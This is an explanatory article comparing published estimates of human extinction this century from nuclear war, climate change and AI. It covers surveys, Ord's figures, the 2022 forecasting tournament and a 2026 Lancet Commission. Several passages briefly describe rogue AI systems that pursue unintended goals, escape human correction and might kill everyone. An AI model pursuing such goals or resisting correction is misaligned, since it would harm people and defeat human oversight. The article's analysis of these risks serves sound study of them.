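# The probability of human extinction this century from nuclear war, climate change and rogue autonomous systems

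## What does it mean to put a probability on human extinction?

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Since about 2000, a small academic field has emerged to study how likely it is in the near future and what might cause it. Philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters have estimated the probability, usually for the next hundred years or by 2100. The causes they compare include nuclear war, climate change and AI systems that escape human control.

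Estimates of the risk vary widely. In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of "existential catastrophe" over the next century at 1 in 6. The most practised forecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but the two figures also describe different events over different periods, so they aren't directly comparable.

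### Extinction and its neighbours

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the field its broader term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, which can be extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery. Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom counted a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as horrible but endurable, since humanity could recover from it.

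In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) lists cases that count as existential catastrophes even though people survive. In one, a nuclear war leaves the survivors at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime uses new technology to take permanent control of the world. In a third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed.

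A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster short of extinction. It has no agreed threshold, but the 2022 tournament used the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

The size of the risk depends heavily on which outcome is being counted. Suppose, using invented figures, that an all-out nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century. If it happens, it is almost certain to kill more than a tenth of humanity, and it has a 1 in 20 chance of permanently ending civilisation (counting extinction) and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The same war is then a 10% risk of mass death on a global scale, a 0.5% risk of existential catastrophe and a 0.01% risk of extinction. Two people could therefore put the risk at 10% and 0.01% while agreeing on all the facts, because they are counting different outcomes.

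Real forecasts show the same spread. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters in the tournament (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people by 2100. They gave only a 0.38% chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which was the tournament's working definition of extinction. The experts put these chances at 12% and 3%.

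In public discussion of AI, people often give a probability of disaster without defining the disaster. "P(doom)" is a person's own probability that AI will lead to disaster, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, depending on who is speaking.

Estimates also differ in what they count as "extinction". Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the worry must be about *premature* extinction. Greaves also notes that replacement by other intelligent and sentient beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute once wrote their credences on a whiteboard, and their extinction question excluded cases in which something better replaces us. Those cases count under the plain definition of extinction, the death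 of every human being.

### What counts as a rogue autonomous system

Rogue autonomous systems are AI systems or machines that act on goals their makers did not intend and that people can no longer stop or correct. Self-replicating machines, which are physical devices or programs that make working copies of themselves without human help, count as rogue once nobody can stop the copying.

The rogue-systems category does not cover people misusing AI. If someone asks an AI system to help design a pathogen and it complies, the system has done what its user wanted, and the deaths are counted under engineered pandemics. Some estimates do include misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists misuse, autonomy, safeguards, institutions and recovery among the topics on which assumptions may differ between estimates. A "chance of extinction from AI" given without a definition may therefore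 include misuse as well as rogue systems.

### Frequency and credence

A probability can describe how often something happens. A fair die shows a three on about one roll in six, which anyone can check by rolling it many times. Weather forecasts roughly fit this pattern, because we can take all the days on which a forecaster gave a 1 in 6 chance of rain and count how many were wet.

We can't estimate the probability of human extinction by counting how often it has happened. It would happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it, as *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article about Ord's figure, explains. Some possible causes do have a track record. The French researcher Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. But the craters only give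 a rate for impacts, and how large an impact would have to be to kill everyone is still a matter of judgement.

The remaining interpretation is credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The article on Ord's figure suggests treating such numbers as a ranking, with asteroids below climate change and climate change below AI. But a ranking leaves out how much the probabilities differ. Someone who gives one hazard a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10 is claiming that the second is a hundred times as likely to cause extinction.

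A credence has to obey the laws of probability, so nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe if the second includes the first. It should change when evidence comes in, and it should allow for model error, the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. It can't be checked as forecasts usually are, because there is no long run of similar cases to show whether events given a probability of "1 in 6" happen one time in six.

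### Splitting the number in two

Most estimates become easier to argue with once they are in two pieces:

P(extinction from X) = P(X happens) × P(extinction given X)

The second factor is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Separating the two factors is useful because estimating them requires different evidence. For nuclear war, the chance that a war happens depends on arsenals, alliances and accidents, while the chance that it causes extinction depends on soot, harvests and where the survivors live.

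Multiplying the probability of nuclear war by the probability that such a war would cause extinction gives a single figure that can hide large disagreements. One analyst might put the chance of nuclear war this century at 50% and the chance that it would kill everyone at 1 in 10,000. Another might put them at 5% and 1 in 1,000. Both arrive at a 0.005% chance of extinction, though they disagree about the politics that could lead to war and the physical effects it would have.

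X also needs a fixed meaning. Defining X as "somebody uses a nuclear weapon" rather than "thousands of warheads hit cities" raises the first factor and lowers the second. Taking the first factor from one definition and the second from the other makes the estimate invalid.

Even a small probability of extinction can matter because the loss would be so large. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the expected loss from an event as its probability times the average loss if it occurs. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction comes to 800,000 expected deaths. This figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and how much to count them is a question of values.

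### From one year to a hundred

Some estimates are for a single year and others for a century. If the chance of extinction is p each year, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred such years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a hundred times. The chance of *not* getting through is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^100

If the yearly risk p is constant, the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is always less than 100 × p but close to it when p is small. A yearly risk of 0.01% becomes 0.995% over a century, and a yearly risk of 1% becomes 63%, where multiplying by 100 would give 100%. Ord's 1 in 6 for the century would correspond to a constant risk of about 0.18% a year.

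The best-known figure for the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%, which gives 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, over a century. It comes from the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in the 2000s. Stern used the figure to discount future benefits, not to measure extinction risk. Economic models usually give benefits less weight the further off they are, but Stern rejected, on ethical grounds, the idea that people's welfare matters less merely because they live later. His only remaining reason to discount later benefits was that there might be no one alive to enjoy them. Discounting by 0.1% a year also kept the sum of all future benefits finite.

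Simon Beard, a Cambridge researcher who catalogued published risk estimates, wrote in the forum thread *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* that Stern chose 0.1% because it was the highest figure Stern could propose without sounding alarmist. This is Beard's interpretation, not Stern's own account. Beard also stressed that 0.1% was meant as a background rate from all causes, not as the chance that climate change kills everyone.

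Other publications then repeated the number, some with less caution. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. A full-page pull quote in the same report called this figure an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, human extinction was over five times likelier than a road accident to kill a typical person. An article in *The Atlantic* centred on this comparison. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016), published in *Fortune*, told readers without qualification that they were more likely to die in an extinction event.

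According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016), a critic on Tumblr then traced the figure to its source, the report's publishers posted an erratum conceding the point, and *The Atlantic* rewrote its article. The magazine's correction note again gave the wrong number (.01 instead of .001). The figure kept circulating. The person who opened the forum thread had been telling people that the risk of extinction this century was around 10%, partly based on Stern's 9.5%, which they accurately described as a modelling assumption.

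Another commenter in the thread raised a second problem with 0.1%. If the yearly risk stayed at that level, civilisation would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, which is about how long agriculture has existed. Uncertainty about the rate can greatly change this result. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%. Averaging the two rates and holding the average fixed gives a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000 years, while calculating the chance of survival at each rate and then averaging gives 45%. Assuming a constant rate is therefore a poor shortcut over 10,000 years but a tolerable one over a century, when the two methods give almost the same risk of extinction (4.9% and 4.8%).

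Risks from different hazards combine the same way as risks from different years. If three independent causes carry risks of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them ends humanity is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.999), or 6.04%. Adding the three risks gives 6.1%, and the difference is negligible for numbers this small.

The assumption that the risks are independent is the weak point. Beard gives the example of a pandemic that causes a nuclear-armed state to collapse and leaves its weapons insecure. The pandemic is a risk factor, meaning that it would not itself cause extinction but makes extinction from another cause more likely. The resulting deaths could be counted under either pandemics or nuclear war. If different teams study the two risks, they might both count these deaths, which makes the total too high, or both leave them out, which makes it too low. Beard thought both errors quite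 likely, given how rarely researchers in the field coordinate.

### How few survivors would be enough?

Extinction is a much higher bar than it sounds. Out of eight billion people, a cause that kills 99.99% leaves about 800,000 alive, a large city's worth. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, judged the chance that humanity would die out within about a generation at different levels of loss:

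| Share of people killed | Survivors | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | less likely than not |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | more likely than not |

The 90% and 99.99% cases already assume wrecked infrastructure and a disrupted climate. The last two rows leave out those conditions, which would make the outlook worse. All the estimates are one researcher's best guesses, and they exclude the risk of a second catastrophe striking the survivors later.

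Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it rises to 45%, but this assumes that a population of 100,000 would almost always die out completely.

The calculation assumes that the groups fail independently, and Rodriguez says that correlated fates would make extinction more likely. A drought in one valley doesn't affect people on another continent, but the calculation no longer holds if one cause reaches every group at once or an adversary seeks them out. This fits Beard's rough list of what could wipe out such an adaptable species: an extremely profound change, a very fast one, one that people choose not to adapt to, or an adversary that can adapt to us. Beard put advanced AI in the last category.

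Published estimates of the smallest group that could recover range from about a hundred people to many thousands, largely because researchers were answering different questions. Several come from research on space travel and settlement. *HERITAGE* (2017) cites the anthropologist John Moore's figure of 150 to 180 people for a 200-year voyage. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that a crew of 98 always survived, whereas a crew of 25 breeding pairs died out about half the time when all inbreeding was forbidden. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) ignored genetics and estimated that it would take at least 110 people to do all the necessary work on Mars.

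The figure of 98 depends on yearly reviews of the population and strict rules about who has children with whom, which are hard to picture among starving survivors. The anthropologist Cameron Smith, who had earlier estimated 14,000, objected in Euronews (2018) that a purely genetic minimum ignores real-world problems, such as a disaster that kills 70% of a small population and can leave the rest unable to find suitable partners. Yet Smith also told Live Science that populations in the low hundreds can probably last for many centuries. Both can be true if 14,000 is a safe number and a few hundred is a precarious one.

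*Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, summarises a rule from conservation biology: an effective population of 50 to avoid inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep the capacity to evolve, though some researchers want to double both. "Effective" means roughly the number who contribute genes to the next generation. For humans, an effective population of 500 means some 2,500 to 5,000 people. Clabby (2010) reported in *A Magic Number?* that an Australian team that looked across species arrived at 5,000 adults, but as a standard for long-term persistence, which is well above what bare survival requires. A population that falls below any of these thresholds does not necessarily die out. Rodriguez, who uses a range of 100 to 1,000, notes that some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years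 ago.

The disagreement over the minimum viable population affects the probability of extinction less than the gap between the estimates suggests. A catastrophe would have to kill 99.9998% of humanity to leave only 14,000 people alive, and 99.999999% to leave only 98. The survivors' location may matter more, because 14,000 people scattered over six continents may not form a single population as they would in one valley. Rodriguez roughly calculates that scattered groups would find each other across distances as large as England, unless fear of infection kept them apart.

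## What estimates exist, and how do the three hazards compare?

Most published estimates deal with a single hazard. Nuclear war, climate change and AI are easier to compare when the same people judge all three in the same way, and only a few attempts come close to that. The oldest considered here, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), reports a poll of people attending a conference in Oxford. Toby Ord published personal estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020 and discussed what had changed since then in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. The most elaborate attempt was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named two threats that could cause extinction this century, but it relied on the tournament for its probabilities.

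| Source | Outcome | By | All causes | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | extinction | 2100 | 19% | 5% | 1% | not asked |
| Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe | about 2120 | 16.7% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 6% | 3% | 0.55% | not asked |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.074% | not asked |
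| Lancet Commission, 2026 | extinction | 2100 | "non-zero" | "non-zero" (malicious use) | "non-zero" | not named for this century |

All the survey and tournament figures are medians. The figures in the AI column cover different risks. The 2008 question was about deaths caused by "superintelligent AI", and Ord's figure is for "unaligned" AI, whose goals differ from what its makers intended. The tournament question covered any extinction caused by AI, including through human misuse. Ord's figure is therefore the closest match to rogue autonomous systems, but it also counts outcomes in which people survive.

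The row for tournament experts also combines more than one panel. Its nuclear figure is the median estimate from 13 nuclear specialists and its AI figure is the median estimate from 29 AI specialists, so the gap between the two figures partly reflects who answered.

### Where the numbers came from

Sandberg and Bostrom circulated their questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in July 2008. They asked for a best guess at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. They ended by asking for the overall risk of extinction.

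The two researchers urged caution about the results. They had left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some people left a blank to mean zero. They also warned of unpacking bias (people tend to give a risk a higher total once it is split into named parts) and the availability heuristic (people overrate whatever comes easily to mind). The respondents had chosen to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than most academics.

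Ord's numbers are one person's best guesses, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Taken literally, a rounded 1 in 1,000 could stand for anything from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300, so his unrounded estimates for nuclear war and climate change could differ tenfold even though both are listed as 1 in 1,000. AI makes up most of his total, and pandemics come next at 1 in 30. If nuclear war and climate change posed no risk, the total would fall only from 16.7% to about 16.5%.

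Each estimate in the tournament took much more work. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts). Over four stages they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote up their arguments and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so for questions about dates after 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored higher the closer they came. Those who predicted others' answers best gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared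 with 3% for all AI experts.

The lower figures would deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at predicting events, but the evidence for this is weak. Superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting *other superforecasters*, and Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

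The experts were an unusual sample too. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction would be unusually open to the possibility. According to the tournament report, the experts can't be taken as representative of their fields.

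The forecasts are also old by the standards of AI. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Why AI usually comes first

AI has the highest figure of the three hazards in every table row that gives numbers. In 2008 it tied with molecular nanotechnology weapons for the highest figure among all the listed causes, at 5% each.

The 2008 respondents thought nuclear war was more likely than superintelligent AI to cause a disaster, but less likely to cause human extinction. They gave a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people before 2100 and a 10% chance that superintelligent AI would. For at least a billion deaths, the figures were 10% for nuclear war and 5% for AI. For extinction, they were 1% and 5%.

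The superforecasters showed the same reversal fourteen years later. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, yet they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of a lesser catastrophe gives a rough conditional probability of extinction, given that catastrophe:

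| Group | Starting point | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 respondents | a billion deaths | 10% | 100% |
| Superforecasters | more than 10% of people dead | 1.9% | 18% |
| Tournament experts | more than 10% of people dead | 6.9% | 25% |

Dividing one median by another is crude, because the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other. But the gap is large in all three groups. Respondents seem to have thought that a nuclear war would kill a great many people but not everyone, and that an AI able to kill a billion people would be much more likely to kill everyone. Much of the case for ranking AI first depends on whether this difference is real.

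Many tournament participants doubted that an AI would kill everyone. According to Hadshar, a common argument for low forecasts was that this would be very difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Participants with higher forecasts replied that an advanced AI might develop technologies nobody has thought of, or might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing something else.

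The low AI figures also reflect doubt that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The higher figures are more relevant for anyone who now thinks such systems are nearly certain to exist by 2070. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so different expectations about the speed of progress can't explain the whole gap.

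At the optimistic end of the tournament's nonzero forecasts, the estimated risk is higher for nuclear war than for AI. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum post on the tournament data, shows that between 3% and 6% of the forecasts on each extinction question were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters. With the zeros excluded, the 5th percentile, which only one in twenty of the remaining forecasts fell below, is about 1 in 11 million a year for nuclear war and about 1 in 83 million a year for AI.

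The ranking also does not determine how people would spend money. The organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the hazards, then the time of 100 new researchers, and then $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. AI received the largest share every time, except that superforecasters in the final survey gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. They may have thought that AI was more neglected in 2022 but that nuclear risk needed more money overall.

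### Nuclear war

The tournament's two groups differed much less over nuclear war than over AI. The nuclear specialists put the probability of a catastrophe at 8%, twice the superforecasters' 4%, and the probability of extinction at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests in its post on nuclear risk that the groups therefore disagreed more about nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities could cause, than about whether a nuclear conflict would happen.

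The institute also surveyed 478 members of the public, whose median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100. That is 27 times the superforecasters' figure, but the public's answers to such questions depend heavily on how the answer is requested. When the organisers asked for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, the public's estimates were about a million times lower.

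Older estimates of the nuclear risk fall both above and below the tournament's. Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of an "infinite impact" from nuclear war by 2115 at 0.005%. Aird extrapolated in 2021 that nuclear risk contributes 1.58 percentage points to total existential risk by 2100. The second figure is more than 300 times the first, a gap far too large for slightly different definitions of the outcome alone to explain easily.

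Ord put the nuclear risk no higher than 1 in 1,000 because, he argued, scientists knew of no way that all-out war with present arsenals could cause human extinction, and had no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. His figure is therefore mostly an allowance for what scientists may have missed.

By 2024 Ord thought the nuclear risk had gone up. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other than anyone had expected when he was writing the book. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. Ord thought stockpiles, which had been shrinking since 1986, would now most likely grow, but his reassurance about extinction applied only to arsenals of their current size. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work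 on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also pulled out of the field.

### Climate change

Ord's 1 in 1,000 is the only figure for climate change in the first table. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't ask about it, although several respondents wrote in "climate-induced disasters" as another risk. The tournament included climate questions, but its extinction questions covered only AI, nuclear weapons, natural causes other than disease, and total extinction risk. The organisers added questions about engineered and natural pathogens in a later survey.

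Climate change is usually ranked at or near the bottom, but that ranking rests on very few estimates. The designers of these surveys apparently considered it an unlikely cause of extinction, or at least a less urgent one to ask about, but their decision to leave it out shouldn't be counted as a low estimate.

The tournament's forecasts do imply a loose upper limit on the risk from climate change. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1%, while their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%. That leaves roughly half a percentage point, or about 1 in 200, for everything else, including climate change and causes nobody has thought of. This remainder is larger than their figure for AI, which may just mean that people answered the overall question separately without adding up the parts.

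In his 2024 talk, Ord said that the climate risk had gone down, partly because emissions are no longer on course for RCP 8.5, the worst of the standard scenarios and the basis for many of the direst predictions. He placed the actual path between the two lowest of the four original scenarios.

The other concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, where "likely" meant a two-thirds chance. That left about a 1 in 6 chance of a value above 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk in Ord's estimate came from those higher values. The IPCC has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C and put the chance of a value above 5°C at 5%.

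Ord pointed out that the two changes lower the estimate for different reasons. People reduced the first danger by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. The climate's sensitivity was the same all along, but researchers found that the worst values were less likely than they had feared.

Ord saw both encouraging and worrying changes in AI. Leading systems had shifted from game-playing agents, which learned only to win, to language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including much of what people have written about right and wrong. These models weren't inherently agents that pursue goals, so the scenario at the centre of his book didn't apply to them directly. But Ord expected people would be able to build powerful agents from them, and developers have since done so, which makes this point less reassuring than it was in 2024. He also thought the race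 between large technology companies had made things worse, while growing government interest had helped.

Ord gave no new numbers because his old ones were rounded and none had changed much. He previously rated climate change and nuclear war as equal risks, but now considers nuclear war the greater of the two. He still rates the risk from AI far above both.

### The Lancet Commission

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its report in Berlin in October 2026. Its co-chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the commission identified 17 threats to health. Headlines, including those of *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) and *Global Experts Identify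 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (IFLScience, 2026), highlighted that two of them have "extinction potential".

Kanem said that two of the commission's 17 threats carry a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century. They are nuclear war leading to global famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons. Climate change is among the other 15, along with obesity, poor education and drug-resistant infections. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, reads the commission as treating climate breakdown as an extinction risk only in later centuries. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100.

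The commission modelled lost health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The commission listed a threat only if it was on course to cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100, about twice the toll of COVID-19. It also estimated how much of the loss policy could still prevent, by comparing the best and worst plausible futures in its model. For obesity, the estimate was 23 billion DALYs.

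A threat can score high on this measure even if it has no chance of killing everyone. If extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of eight billion people, the total loss would be 320 billion DALYs. The preventable loss from obesity would then equal the expected loss from a 7% chance of extinction, which is higher than the tournament experts' figure for all causes combined. Being on the list is therefore not evidence that a threat could end humanity, so the commission had to judge extinction separately.

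The report relied on expert opinion and the 2022 tournament for that. The probabilities Anderson quotes from the report, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, are the tournament's AI figures, so the report adds no independent support for them. Cribb calls the report the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of human extinction this century from current data, but these figures were four years old when it came out. Anderson contrasts them with the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger gave a personal estimate above 10% for the next decade alone.

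The figures also don't quite match the threat. The commission named malicious use, whereas the tournament's question covered extinction from AI of any kind, including systems that nobody can control. The commission's warning about AI overlaps heavily with the risk of engineered pandemics, and it isn't evidence for or against loss of control.

### Disagreement within each hazard

Estimates for the same hazard often differ more than one group's estimates for different hazards. In the first table, the highest figure for AI is 26 times the lowest, and the highest for nuclear war is about 14 times the lowest. In both tournament groups, the figure for AI is only about five times the figure for nuclear war. The nuclear specialists gave extinction from nuclear war a higher probability (0.55%) than the superforecasters gave extinction from AI (0.38%).

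The range is far wider if it includes estimates that deal with AI alone. Hadshar's comparison includes Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

Ord and the superforecasters disagree on some of the ratios between hazards, although Hadshar writes that they differ only on how large the risks are. Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the superforecasters only five times. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times that from nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters think nuclear war is seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. They roughly agree on how nuclear war compares with natural hazards, putting its risk at 10 times (Ord) and 17 times (the superforecasters) that from natural hazards.

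Four months of argument did little to close these gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants later said that feedback could take more than a week to arrive, teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, and many of the written notes were hasty. One participant had wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions, which is hard to do in a comment thread. The format may therefore have contributed as much to the failure to converge as the strength of the arguments did.

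The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These results therefore don't show which group to trust.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens. This suggests that each estimate partly reflects a person's general sense of how fragile humanity is, rather than the specific hazard. Comparing one group's figure for AI with another group's figure for nuclear war therefore partly compares the two groups' outlooks. Comparing hazards within a single group avoids that problem. In both tournament groups and the 2008 survey, the estimate for AI was about five times the estimate for nuclear war. No group in the table gave an estimate for climate change.

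## What does the historical record say about extinction and nuclear war?

Researchers know roughly how long humanity has survived, and that record puts a fairly tight limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. It puts almost no limit on the risk from nuclear weapons, because they have existed for only 81 years. Estimates of the nuclear risk draw on the absence of nuclear war since 1945, on false alarms and crises, and on the judgement of specialists.

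### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

If all natural hazards together, known and unknown, carry a constant yearly extinction rate μ, humanity's chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Long survival would be unlikely if μ were high, so humanity's long history is evidence against a high rate.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) applied this reasoning to fossils in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Anatomically modern humans lived in Ethiopia about 195,000 years ago, so the researchers took 200,000 years as a cautious figure for humanity's age. They repeated the calculation using the ages of an older fossil from Morocco and of the whole genus *Homo*, which includes extinct relatives such as *Homo erectus*.

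| Record of survival | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in a million chance of lasting that long | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years (Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

The column headings give the chance of surviving if the risk is that high, not the chance that the risk is that high. Working out the second from the first requires a starting opinion about how likely each level of risk is. Someone who at first thinks a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 is just as likely as one of 1 in a million should, after learning that humanity has lasted 200,000 years, favour the lower risk by more than a million to one. Only a very odd starting opinion would outweigh evidence that strong. If the higher risk is 1 in 87,000 instead,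 the same person should still give it a probability of about 11%. A natural risk above 1 in 87,000 a year is therefore unlikely, and one above 1 in 14,000 is close to impossible.

Over a century, 1 in 14,000 a year comes to 0.7%, and 1 in 870,000 a year comes to about 0.01%. The lower figure is close to Ord's estimate for natural hazards in *The Precipice*, but Ord co-wrote the paper, so the agreement isn't independent support. The Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year is 14 times the 1-in-14,000 limit on natural risk. If that rate were correct, more than nine-tenths of it would have to come from human causes.

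The figure for the genus needs more caution than the figure for modern humans. Several species of *Homo* died out during those 2 million years while others survived, so the record of the genus may understate the extinction risk for any one species. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is above the 1 in 870,000 limit but far below 1 in 14,000.

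Other records fit the looser limits well. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Geologists count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, and asteroids at least 5 km across strike roughly every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, happening every 17,000 years by one estimate. The natural risk would be well above 1 in 87,000 if each of them threatened to kill everyone, but they probably don't come close to causing extinction. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years took place about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

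None of this puts an upper limit on the risk from new hazards, because the calculation works only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over the whole period. People 100,000 years ago didn't face nuclear weapons, rapid man-made warming or AI. By the same formula, 81 years of survival alongside nuclear weapons make a yearly extinction risk above 17% nearly impossible and one above about 3% unlikely. Nobody in the debate thinks the risk is close to that high, so the record doesn't help to choose between their estimates.

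Some hazards are partly natural. For example, air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that an extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year would mean that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the tightest limit on the past risk.

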